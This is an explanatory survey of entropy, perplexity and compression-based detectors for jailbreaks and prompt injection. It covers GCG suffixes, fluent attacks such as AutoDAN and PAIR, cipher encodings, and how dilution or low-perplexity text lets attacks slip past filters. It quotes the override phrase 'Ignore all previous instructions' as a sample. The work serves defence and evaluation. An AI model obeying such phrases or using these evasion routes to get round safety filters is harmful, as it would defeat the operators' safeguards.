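# Entropy and chaos measures for detecting adversarial prompts, and how they hold up against attackers who adapt

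## What do statistical detectors of adversarial prompts measure?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and an adversarial prompt is an input written or computed to make such a model misbehave. Statistical detectors try to catch these prompts without interpreting what they ask for. They compute a number from the text, or from the model's predictions along the text, and flag the prompt if the number is abnormal. The main alternative is a guard model, a second language model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Guard models take meaning into account, but they add a model call to every request. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) reports that two versions of Meta's LLaMA Guard took a little over half a second per prompt on a data-centre GPU. The main appeal of statistical detectors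 is that many of their scores are by-products of computation the protected model already performs.

### Tokens and predictions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. OpenAI estimates that a token of English is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, though the token count for the same text can vary by model. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of a sentence about the water of Walden Pond that breaks off after "so beautifully", where "blue" or "clear" would be likely to come next and "refrigerator" would not.

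A chat model writes an answer by picking a token from this distribution, appending it and predicting again. It also produces a distribution at every position of the prompt, even though the user has already supplied the next token there. Most statistical detectors use these predictions, which otherwise go unused.

### What attackers write

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the model's own user to get around restrictions on its output. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will process, and the user is often the victim. The attack works because models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The security organisation OWASP uses "prompt injection" more broadly in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, for any prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways, which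 would include jailbreaks. The narrower sense is more useful for detection because it places the suspicious text inside material that somebody else wrote. Jailbreaks have had far more attention. Of the 932 security papers collected in *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), 712 covered jailbreaking and 192 covered prompt injection.

A statistical detector's result depends more on how the attacker produced the text than on the attacker's goal. The best-known kind of adversarial text is the adversarial suffix, a string that an automated search finds and the attacker appends to a request. The standard search is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which appears in 376 of the papers that Iyer and colleagues collected, under 29 names. It tries out token substitutions and keeps those that make compliance more likely. The search doesn't reward readable text, so the result is usually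 gibberish, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* when they proposed filtering it.

*Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes later automated attacks that aim to replace GCG's unreadable output with fluent text. One of them, AutoDAN, builds a suffix token by token and favours readable choices. (A different method, also called AutoDAN, evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm.) Attackers can also have another language model write the prompt. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) gives the example of PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly refines a prompt against its target.

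People also write jailbreaks by hand. They may ask the model to play a character who has no rules, or wrap the request in a persuasive story, and the result is ordinary prose. Persuasion and deception make up a substantial share of the taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues, 122 of its 507 categories. Encoded requests are harder to classify, because a person chooses the encoding, such as Morse code or a simple cipher, but the text no longer reads as language.

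### Uncertainty before a token, surprise after it

Write $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \log p(v \mid x_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Entropy is low when one token takes nearly all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Its value depends only on the context, so it exists before $x_t$ arrives. Surprisal is the quantity that depends on what actually came:

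$$s_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Both are measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A token's surprisal is then the ideal number of bits for storing it, given the model's probabilities (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026, *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a vocabulary holds only four tokens, A to D, and that token D arrives.

| Prediction | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) | Surprisal of D (bits) |
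|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 6.64 |
| Undecided | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The confident prediction has about an eighth of the entropy of the undecided one, and yet D's surprisal after it is more than three times as large. So a detector that tracks entropy and one that tracks surprisal can disagree completely about the same token. (The shock does not vanish from the entropy record altogether, since D becomes part of the context and can change the entropy at the *next* position.)

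Entropy is the average surprisal to expect if the next token is drawn from the model's distribution. *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times* (Pimentel, Meister and colleagues, 2022) used this relation to separate anticipation from reaction in human readers. A word's surprisal can affect readers only after the word appears, whereas entropy can affect them beforehand. Entropy predicted reading times better than surprisal did in two of the four datasets, which is decent evidence that the distinction matters in practice.

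Real prompts don't come from the model's own distribution. If text comes from a source $p$ and the model predicts with $q$, the average surprisal is the cross-entropy

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \parallel q)$$

where the last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra cost of predicting with the wrong distribution. A search that ignores readability is a source very unlike ordinary writing, so one would expect that term to be large for its output.

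Perplexity turns the average surprisal of a text of $T$ tokens into a single score:

$$\mathrm{PP} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\right)$$

This form assumes natural logarithms. With bits, the base of the exponential is 2 instead of e, and the result is the same. A perplexity of 8 means the text was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

Averaging can hide a short attack in a long prompt. For example, a prompt might have 40 ordinary tokens at 3 bits each, followed by a 10-token suffix at 12 bits each. The ordinary part alone has a perplexity of 8 and the suffix alone has 4,096, but the whole prompt averages 4.8 bits per token, for a perplexity of about 28. To catch such attacks, windowed perplexity scores short stretches separately and keeps the highest score.

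### Four quantities called entropy

The formula for $H_t$ works on any probability distribution, and researchers have applied it to several, so "the entropy of the prompt" can refer to unrelated quantities in different papers.

The simplest version of entropy needs no language model. It treats the frequency of each character or token in the text as its probability and ignores order. A long run of alternating *a*s and *b*s therefore scores 1 bit per letter, the maximum for two symbols, even though each letter after the first is fully predictable from the one before.

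Such patterns affect a language model's predictions and change how the entropy of those predictions, $H_t$ above, varies along the prompt. Alshaalan and Rodrigues record $H_t$ at each position, treat the sequence as a time series, and look for the point where it shifts. Their method requires the model's token probabilities, which a company running its own model has but a customer of a closed service may not.

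Researchers can also take readings at inner layers. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. Normally only the last layer's state becomes a prediction. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, apply a technique called the logit lens, which skips the remaining layers and converts an intermediate state straight into token probabilities:

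$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, h_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns final states into token scores, and softmax converts those scores into probabilities. Each layer then has its own entropy sequence. These sequences are diagnostic, since the model never picks a token from an intermediate layer's distribution, and computing them requires access to the model's internals.

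The fourth quantity is how spread out the model's predictions are once it starts to answer. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) uses a measure closely related to entropy, the probability of the first answer token, and reports lower confidence after jailbreaks than after harmless prompts in almost all the cases it examined. Output measures depend on how the model responds, so they can in principle detect an adversarial prompt even when its wording is unremarkable.

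*TERM* (2026) computes the entropy of attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current computation. A smaller line of work instead measures how strongly a model reacts to small changes in its input. It uses the Lyapunov exponent from chaos theory, which is the average exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate.

### Scoring a detector

All these methods produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a prompt counts as suspicious. Suppose a detector processes 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, with these results:

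| | Attacks | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 100 |
| Passed | 20 | 900 |

The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of attacks flagged, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts flagged, here 10%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 80 out of 180, or 44%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

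which comes to 0.57.

F1 depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test. With 1,000 attacks instead of 100 and the same two rates, it would rise to 0.84 even though the detector had not improved. This matters for published results because many test sets have equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, unlike real traffic. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use 1,012 of each for their main comparison, but they also built a more realistic stream with 724 attacks among 17,297 prompts. On that stream, a detector with the rates in the table would catch about 580 attacks and raise about 1,660 false alarms, so roughly three in four flags would be wrong.

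AUROC measures how well a score separates attacks from harmless prompts without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt. If three attacks score 9, 6 and 3, and three harmless prompts score 5, 2 and 1, the attack scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of attacks to harmless prompts, so it is useful for comparing signals. But a deployed filter must run at one threshold, and a detector with a fairly good AUROC can still catch few attacks at any false positive rate that users would tolerate.

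These figures don't show how the attacks were made, which may be the most important fact about a test. The attacks in a fixed test set were made before the detector existed, or at least without regard to it. A real attacker may know about the detector and design around it, which makes the attack adaptive. Jain and colleagues distinguish a white-box attacker, who knows every part of the defence, from a gray-box attacker, who lacks access to key parts such as the detection model. Either attacker needs a prompt that passes the filter *and* still works on the model, so the attack success rate with the detector in place is more informative than the catch rate.

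An attack can also be adapted to a defence other than the one being evaluated. The test set of Alshaalan and Rodrigues includes suffixes optimised to get past LLaMA Guard. These make the test harder for LLaMA Guard, but they don't make it an adaptive test of the entropy detector.

### The shared assumption

Every method here assumes that malicious text is statistically unusual, and none measures harm directly. Jain and colleagues set their filter's threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that none of those requests would trigger it. The filter targets the strange string attached to a request and passes the request itself. Alshaalan and Rodrigues likewise observed that ordinary and malicious requests have similar entropy, and that the optimised suffix tends to shift it.

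Whether a prompt looks unusual depends on what it is compared with. A perplexity filter compares it with the text the model has learned to predict. For prompt injection, the natural comparison is with the rest of the document. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) treats injected instructions as the work of a second author, whose commands and capital letters clash with the surrounding prose, and measures the change of style between neighbouring passages. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* extends the idea to outputs. Its hypothesis is that jailbreaks lie outside the model's training distribution and so disrupt its prediction of the first answer token.

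The assumption is safest for gibberish built by automated search. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack whose text people cannot interpret, but did poorly against one that produced readable text. There is a theoretical reason to expect such failures. NIST cites an impossibility result for detecting out-of-distribution inputs when their distribution overlaps with the normal one. Harmless prompts can also cause overlap. Multilingual or noisy questions can have high perplexity, and in *TERM*'s example traces, the attention signal fluctuates on harmless prompts too.

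## What can the entropy of the text alone reveal?

The cheapest statistical score for a prompt is the entropy of its symbol counts, where the symbols can be characters, words or tokens. If symbol $i$ occurs $n_i$ times in a text of $n$ symbols, the estimate is

$$\hat H = -\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\log_2\frac{n_i}{n}$$

Computing word entropy takes one pass over the text, but the result depends only on how often each word appears, not on the words' meaning or order. "Ignore all previous instructions" is a classic opening for a prompt injection. Its four words are all different, so each has a share of one quarter and the word entropy is 2 bits. "Please water the plants" also has four different words, so its entropy is the same. Reordering words doesn't change their counts, so "instructions previous all ignore" scores 2 bits too.

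Counting characters instead of words does give the two sentences different scores. With capitals ignored and spaces included, the injection has 3.76 bits per character and the gardening request has 3.29. But the injection is longer, at 32 characters against 23, and contains 15 different characters against 11, so a threshold between these two scores would be a poor test of malice.

### The length problem

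A text of $n$ symbols has an entropy of at most $\log_2 n$ bits, and reaches this limit only if every symbol is different. The limit matters for prompts because many are short, and the suspicious part may be shorter still.

Base64 encodes arbitrary data using 64 different characters. If each character is chosen at random, the source has an entropy of 6 bits per character, but the measured entropy of a 32-character string cannot exceed 5 bits. It is usually lower because some characters repeat by chance. On average, such a string contains only about 25 different characters and has a measured entropy of about 4.6 bits.

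The plain estimate is biased low for any source with more than one possible symbol. In a small sample, chance favours some symbols and leaves out others, so the counts tend to look more uneven than the source really is. The standard first-order remedy is the Miller–Madow correction, which in bits is

$$\hat H_{\mathrm{MM}} = \hat H + \frac{m-1}{2n\ln 2}$$

where $m$ is the number of different symbols that occur in the text. For the random string it adds about 0.55 bits, which brings the estimate to about 5.1 and still leaves it 0.9 bits short. The correction works well when the text is long compared with the alphabet, and here the alphabet is twice as long as the text.

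A detector can partly avoid this problem by comparing each prompt only with harmless text of the same length, but it then needs a separate threshold for each length. Scoring short stretches separately, as windowed perplexity does, makes the bias worse.

### Which strings stand out

Character entropy is most useful for detecting long random strings and blocks of Base64, which score high because they use many symbols fairly evenly. Heavy repetition produces low word entropy. A four-word phrase repeated 100 times has a word entropy of 2 bits, while a 400-word text could reach 8.6.

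Other encodings are harder to detect by entropy. Hexadecimal uses 16 symbols, so its entropy can't exceed 4 bits per character, which is about what lower-case English letters and spaces produce. A filter that flags only high entropy would miss it. A Caesar cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Each letter's count passes to its replacement, so the character entropy stays the same. Writing the text backwards doesn't change it either.

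The average number of characters per token does catch these ciphers. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) uses this measure in a filter that needs only the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Common tokenizers are built by repeatedly merging frequent pairs of symbols in a large collection of text, so familiar words become single tokens and unfamiliar strings break into short pieces. In one example, a 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a Caesar shift.

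They applied five encodings to about 20,000 English prompts and tested the filter with four tokenizers. The accuracies in the table below are their results, while the entropy column is deduced from how each encoding works.

| Encoding | Character entropy of the result | Accuracy of the characters-per-token filter |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | At most 1 bit, without spaces | 99.4–99.8% |
| Base64 | Up to 6 bits | 99.4–99.8% |
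| Leetspeak (digits for letters) | Roughly unchanged | 99.4–99.8% |
| Caesar cipher | Unchanged | 99.4–99.8% |
| Reversed text | Unchanged | 99.1–99.7% |

Zychlinski and Kainan seem to have picked their thresholds on the same prompts they scored. With one threshold per tokenizer and so many prompts, this probably inflates the accuracy very little. A bigger concern is that the harmless prompts were ordinary English. Chinese and Arabic break into short tokens, as encoded text does, and Zychlinski and Kainan needed a second tokenizer, trained mainly on English, to tell them apart from encoded text.

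Harmless technical material is a problem for all of these counts. A developer may paste in an access key or a file's hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents. Good keys are random by design, so counting symbols cannot distinguish one from a random string meant to do harm. Source code has unusual punctuation and invented names, while tables and logs are highly repetitive. A detector that flags both extremes of entropy will therefore tend to raise false alarms for programmers and analysts.

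One alternative is to decode the suspicious block and inspect the result. The rule-based layer in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) does this for Base64, hexadecimal and several other encodings, including ROT13 (a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13). It then checks the text against 93 patterns associated with attacks. Decoding can distinguish an encoded instruction from an access key, which entropy can't do, but it only works for encodings the designer anticipated.

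### Compression as a measure of complexity

Unlike symbol counts, compression takes order into account. The usual score is the compression ratio, the compressed size divided by the original size, so text that is hard to compress has a high ratio. The program gzip replaces strings that have already occurred within the last 32 kilobytes with short references to the earlier copy, so a long run of alternating *a*s and *b*s shrinks to almost nothing. It then gives frequent symbols shorter codes.

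The theoretical quantity behind this is Kolmogorov complexity, written $K(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text $x$. No algorithm can compute it for every text. A compressor $C$ does give an upper bound, which Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, states as

$$K(x) \le |C(x)| + c_C$$

Here $|C(x)|$ is the compressed length and $c_C$ is a constant that depends on the compressor but not on the text. The bound holds because the compressed file and a program to unpack it together produce $x$.

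Compressed length gives only an upper bound on a text's complexity. A text that compresses well has a short description, but one that compresses badly may be complex or may have a pattern that the compressor missed. For example, a short program can generate a million digits of pi, but gzip compresses them no better than random digits.

The bound can also be very loose for ordinary language. Hurwitz and colleagues report that gzip compresses a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 323 megabytes, while the best neural compressor compresses it to about 97, including the size of the program in both cases. So at least two-thirds of gzip's output is redundancy that a better predictor can remove.

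Compression ratios also depend on length when prompts are short. A gzip file has at least 18 bytes of header and trailer, and a short sentence has few repeats to compress. "Ignore all previous instructions" grows from 32 bytes to 52, a ratio of about 1.6. The harmless "Please water the plants" grows from 23 bytes to 43, a ratio of about 1.9, so it looks more "complex" only because it is shorter.

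### Why compression and perplexity can disagree

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that compression and perplexity did not rank 200 samples of human and machine-written text similarly, even though both measure how predictable a text is.

| | Gzip ratio | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.541 | 40.0 |
| Machine text | 0.587 | 30.2 |

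The machine text was harder to compress but easier for GPT-2, a small language model, to predict. Gzip starts each file with no information about English, so the first appearance of a word takes many bits to encode, even if any reader could have guessed it. A language model has already learned which words tend to follow which. Text with predictable wording but little repetition will therefore compress badly and still have low perplexity.

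That fits Creanga and Dinu's suggestion that language models choose safe continuations but draw on a wider vocabulary than human writers do. Length may also account for part of the gap. The human texts in their study contained more verbs on average (62 against 50), which suggests that they were longer and gave gzip more material to refer back to. Most of the machine text in their main dataset came from one model, Bloomz, so the direction of the difference may not hold for newer models.

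None of these samples were attacks, so the result gives no detection rate for jailbreaks. But it does mean that a compression filter isn't a low-compute substitute for a perplexity filter. If an attacker has a language model write the prompt, one filter could make it look more suspicious and the other less.

### Does entropy add anything to a prompt classifier?

A weak signal can still be useful in combination with others. The practitioners' guide *input detection strategies* lists the entropy of the character distribution and punctuation patterns among the features an anomaly detector can use. Researchers can measure a feature's contribution with an ablation, in which they train or run the detector with and without the feature and compare the results. Published ablations of prompt classifiers cover several kinds of hand-made feature, but none of those discussed here isolates symbol-count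 entropy, so they don't show how much it contributes to detecting adversarial prompts.

The measures most similar to entropy in a tested prompt detector are the vocabulary measures in *Beyond Pattern Matching*. It compares neighbouring passages on nine features of writing style, computed over windows of 50 tokens. One is the share of the vocabulary that occurs only once, and another is Yule's K, which rises with the chance that two words drawn from the text are the same.

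Adding this detector to a set of rules raised F1 from 0.889 to 1.000 on 80 synthetic documents, which the author had built knowing what the detector measured. It changed nothing on five public datasets, mostly because it doesn't run on texts under 100 tokens, where its estimates are unstable. On a separate set of 50 business documents, the detector alone caught none of the 30 injections. The ablation switches all nine features on or off together, so the gain on the synthetic documents can't be credited to the vocabulary measures.

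Other classifiers improve detection by using features that entropy does not measure. *Detection Method for Prompt Injection* (Ji, Li and Mao, 2025) added keyword and sentence-pattern features to a trained language classifier, and F1 on one outside test set rose from 0.84 to 0.90. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) used TF-IDF, which scores each word by how often it occurs in a prompt and how rare it is elsewhere. Simple classifiers built on these scores reached an AUROC between 0.954 and 0.987 on known types of jailbreak. The study left out random character strings, the attacks that entropy should detect best, so it isn't a fair comparison of the two approaches. Its results suggest that for jailbreaks in ordinary prose, which words appear is much more informative than how evenly the words are distributed.

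Ablations that isolate entropy or something like it come from neighbouring problems. *ACTS* (2026) tested whether a classifier could identify which cipher had produced a piece of encrypted data. The classifier was right 70.6% of the time without entropy and 69.9% with entropy alone. That difference is within the noise for 2,100 test samples, so entropy carried information, but the other features already supplied it. *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection* (2026), a study of machine-written text, scrambled one group of features at a time and measured how much performance fell. Scrambling the language-model probabilities lowered performance by 0.299, compared with 0.035 for vocabulary diversity. If prompts behave similarly, symbol entropy would add little to a detector that already uses a language model, though it might still help where running one is impractical.

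Any direct test would also depend heavily on the harmless prompts it used. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, added hand-made flags for suspicious phrases to a TF-IDF classifier. The flags raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.92 on test data similar to the training data, but lowered it from 0.92 to 0.78 on a set that mixed injections with harmless prompts containing attack-like wording. A comparable test of entropy would use harmless prompts full of keys, hashes, code and tables.

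## Does perplexity expose machine-optimised prompts?

The GCG search became public in July 2023. Within four months, three groups had proposed using perplexity to detect its gibberish suffixes, and all three reported detection rates close to 100%. Those rates apply to the search methods of that year. By 2025, Zychlinski and Kainan were describing perplexity filters as a classical approach.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored the perplexity of whole prompts with GPT-2. Jain and colleagues had each of five chat models score the prompts sent to it. In *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used the smallest GPT-2 model to label individual tokens.

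| Study | Test data | Threshold | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alon and Kamfonas | 1,407 search-built prompts, 79 hand-written jailbreaks, about 175,000 harmless prompts | 997 for perplexity alone; a trained classifier for perplexity plus length | Classifier: 355 of 359 suffixes, 0 of 23 hand-written | Classifier: about 1 in 26,000 (estimated below) |
| Jain and colleagues | GCG suffixes on plainly worded harmful requests; ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval | Highest perplexity among the plain requests | 99–100% | 6.3% for whole prompts, 8.9% with windows |
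| Hu and colleagues | 107 requests with GCG suffixes, 107 without | None; the method weighs two explanations for each token | 107 of 107 | 0 of 107 |

### Why gibberish scores so high

Suppose that an attacker picked each suffix token at random from a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Each token would then have probability $1/V$. For a text of $T$ tokens, the log of the ratio between its probability as random text and its probability under the language model is

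$$\log\frac{(1/V)^T}{\prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{<t})} = \sum_t s_t - T\log V = T\,(\log \mathrm{PP} - \log V)$$

For texts of the same length, ranking by this ratio is the same as ranking by perplexity. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, says that no other test with the same false positive rate can catch more of the random texts. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) uses the same argument and reports almost perfect separation between real user queries and 128 strings from a GCG-based search. (The strings were fingerprints that let a model's owner recognise it, not jailbreaks.)

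A real suffix isn't quite random, since the search selected it for its effect, but it seems to be close enough. The argument also assumes that harmless prompts look like samples from the language model, but people type many harmless things to which GPT-2 assigns a low probability.

### One threshold for every prompt

In the study by Alon and Kamfonas, nearly 90% of the prompts built by automated search had a perplexity above 1,000, and every genuine attack among them was above 200. The prompts that weren't genuine attacks were placeholders that still contained the search's starting text, a row of exclamation marks. These scored below 18 because repetition is easy to predict, even when it looks odd.

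Some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, and the high scorers tended to contain code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. A short text has few other tokens to offset a surprising one. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), which also used GPT-2 for scoring, reports that "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 and that doubling the final "d" raises it to 1,045. That typo would push the sentence over a filter threshold of 1,000, but it would barely change the average in a hundred-word prompt.

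The suffix attacks were never that short, because each added a long string to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a second filter on both perplexity and length in tokens. It used LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, and could learn to treat high perplexity as suspicious in a prompt of 40 tokens but normal in a prompt of three.

They compared the filters by F2, a relative of F1 that gives more weight to recall. With TP for attacks caught, FN for attacks missed and FP for false alarms,

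$$F_2 = \frac{5\,\mathrm{TP}}{5\,\mathrm{TP} + 4\,\mathrm{FN} + \mathrm{FP}}$$

They give each filter's F2 both with and without the 23 hand-written jailbreaks in the test set. If a filter missed all 23, the two scores are enough to estimate its false alarms. Except for the 355, the figures in the last two columns below are estimates made this way.

| Filter | F2 | F2 without hand-written jailbreaks | Suffixes caught, of 359 | False alarms, of about 26,000 |
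|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | 350 or more | 230–270 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | 325–340 | 20–90 |
| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 355 | About 1 |

A perplexity threshold of 400 gives a false positive rate of roughly 1%. Attacks made up over 1% of the prompts in the test, so about two in five flags were wrong. Adding prompt length to the detector removed nearly all of these errors.

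The improvement depends on the attacks having a typical length, though. All of them combined a short request with a suffix from the same search, so their lengths fell within a narrow range. A long document ending in the same suffix would fall outside that range, and the suffix would affect its perplexity much less.

### Dilution and windows

If five ordinary tokens have surprisals of 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2 bits, their average is 1.8 bits and their perplexity is about 3.5. Adding three tokens of 13 bits each raises the average to 6 bits and the perplexity of the whole prompt to 64. The last three tokens, scored as a separate window, have a perplexity of 8,192.

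The gap widens with a longer prompt. If 100 ordinary tokens averaging 1.8 bits come before the same three tokens, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 4.4, which no filter would flag, while the last window still has a perplexity of 8,192.

Short windows can also flag harmless text, which occasionally contains a 13-bit token such as a surname or a product code. The next table compares one such token with the three-token suffix, assuming all other tokens have 1.8 bits each and the window is in the best position.

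| Window length | Highest score, one rare token | Highest score, three-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| 3 tokens | 46 | 8,192 |
| 10 tokens | 7.6 | 36 |
| Whole prompt (100 ordinary tokens) | 3.8 | 4.4 |

A one-token window can't tell the two apart, and a ten-token window dilutes the suffix again. The best window is about as long as the suffix, but the defender doesn't know that length in advance. Position also matters if the windows don't overlap. Jain and colleagues cut each prompt into consecutive 10-token windows and used 20-token suffixes, so at least one window always fell entirely inside the suffix. A 10-token suffix could be split between two windows that both also contain ordinary text.

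Their test could show little benefit from windows because the requests were short, so there was little dilution, and the whole-prompt filter already let through at most 1% of the attacks on any model. Windows raised the average false positive rate from 6.3% to 8.9%, but the effect varied a lot between models. The rate rose from 5.7% to 16.2% for Guanaco and fell from 4.4% to 2.5% for ChatGLM.

One reason to expect more false alarms is that a longer prompt has more windows, each another chance to cross the threshold. If a harmless window crosses it 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, a harmless prompt with 20 windows will raise a false alarm 9.5% of the time. A single threshold for the highest window perplexity therefore causes more false alarms on long prompts, while a single threshold for average perplexity causes more on short ones.

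Jain and colleagues judged that rejecting about one harmless prompt in ten would be untenable. They suggested using the filter to select prompts for further defences, such as paraphrasing, instead of rejecting them outright.

### Labelling individual tokens

Hu and colleagues avoid choosing a window length. Their method gives each token a label $c_t$, which is 0 for ordinary text and 1 for adversarial text, and picks the set of labels with the lowest total cost:

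$$\min_{c}\ \sum_t \big[(1-c_t)\,s_t + c_t\,(\log V + \mu)\big] + \lambda \sum_t |c_{t+1}-c_t|$$

Labelling a token as ordinary adds a penalty equal to its surprisal under GPT-2. Labelling it as adversarial adds a fixed penalty, equal to the surprisal of a token picked at random from $V$ printable tokens plus an adjustment $\mu$ for how common attacks are. Each change of label along the prompt adds a further penalty of $\lambda$.

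Suppose the fixed amount is 10 bits per token and $\lambda$ is 5 bits per label change. Three final tokens of 13 bits each total 39 bits as ordinary text and 35 bits as adversarial text (30 plus one label change), so the method flags them. It does not flag a single 13-bit token in the middle of a prompt, because the total is 13 bits as ordinary text and 20 bits as adversarial text (10 plus two label changes).

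Choosing $\lambda$ involves a similar trade-off to choosing a window length, since a high value misses short suffixes and a low one flags rare words. But the method allows for a suffix of any length, starting anywhere. It also shows where the suspicious text is, so an operator could inspect or remove it. A second version estimates the probability that each token, and the prompt as a whole, is adversarial.

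At the default settings, the two versions found 98% of the suffix tokens, and about 90% of the tokens they flagged belonged to a suffix. Token-level F1 was about 0.94. It rose to 0.98 after tuning $\lambda$ and $\mu$, apparently on the same prompts, and above 0.99 with the larger Llama 2 models. The smallest GPT-2 already classified whole prompts perfectly, and it runs on an ordinary processor with less than a gigabyte of memory.

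The perfect score is weak evidence about false alarms in practice. With no errors in 107 prompts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The prompts without suffixes were also plain English requests from the same source as the attacks, so the test didn't include the code, mathematics and foreign-language text that caused problems for Alon and Kamfonas.

### A by-product of early search methods

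GCG's prompts had high perplexity because its search does not select for readability. Most token sequences are gibberish, so the search nearly always produced gibberish, but readable text can also work as a jailbreak.

There were signs of this in 2023. The hand-written jailbreaks collected by Alon and Kamfonas had perplexities similar to those of ordinary prompts, so their classifier missed every one in the test set. They also cited a 2020 attack on grammar-analysis systems that was designed to keep GPT-2 perplexity low, and acknowledged that their filter would be no use against attacks as fluent as human text. Jain and colleagues found that it was hard to produce a working jailbreak with low perplexity using the search methods then available, but warned that this could change quickly.

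Attacks did change, with fluent methods such as AutoDAN and PAIR. Yi and colleagues link the growing interest in low-perplexity attacks to the number of defences that filter out high-perplexity prompts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes low perplexity as a de facto constraint on attacks.

In their main benchmark, Alshaalan and Rodrigues match harmless prompts and attacks so that they have similar perplexity, which means perplexity alone can't easily separate them. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter tested at five thresholds never flagged a fluent jailbreak. Such a filter can still block unmodified GCG suffixes with little compute, but low perplexity is not evidence that a prompt is safe.

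### Perplexity on prompt injection

Prompt injection is easier to filter in one respect, because the defender knows which text came from outside and can score it separately. It is still hard to detect because the injected instructions are often ordinary sentences.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) tested perplexity detection on seven language tasks, such as summarising news or detecting spam. Each task served both as the system's real job and as the job the attacker tried to substitute, which gave 49 combinations. The injections combined several hand-written tricks. Llama-2-13b-chat computed the perplexity, and each task had its own threshold, set so that at most 1 of 100 clean samples would exceed it.

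| The system's real task | Injections caught, whole text | Injections caught, windows |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting duplicate sentences | 23% | 60% |
| Natural language inference | 17% | 43% |
| Summarisation | 3% | 25% |
| Sentiment analysis | 0% | 6% |
| Grammar correction, hate detection, spam detection (each) | 0% | 1% |

On average, the whole-text filter caught about 6% of injections and the windowed filter about 20%. False positive rates on fresh data ranged from 0% to 4%. According to the benchmark, the filters miss most injections because text containing one still reads well.

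The differences between tasks probably come from the clean data. The three tasks with the best results mostly use edited prose, such as news. The others use film reviews, text messages, tweets and sentences by people learning English. When the clean data contains messy writing, the threshold has to be higher, and a well-written injection easily falls below it.

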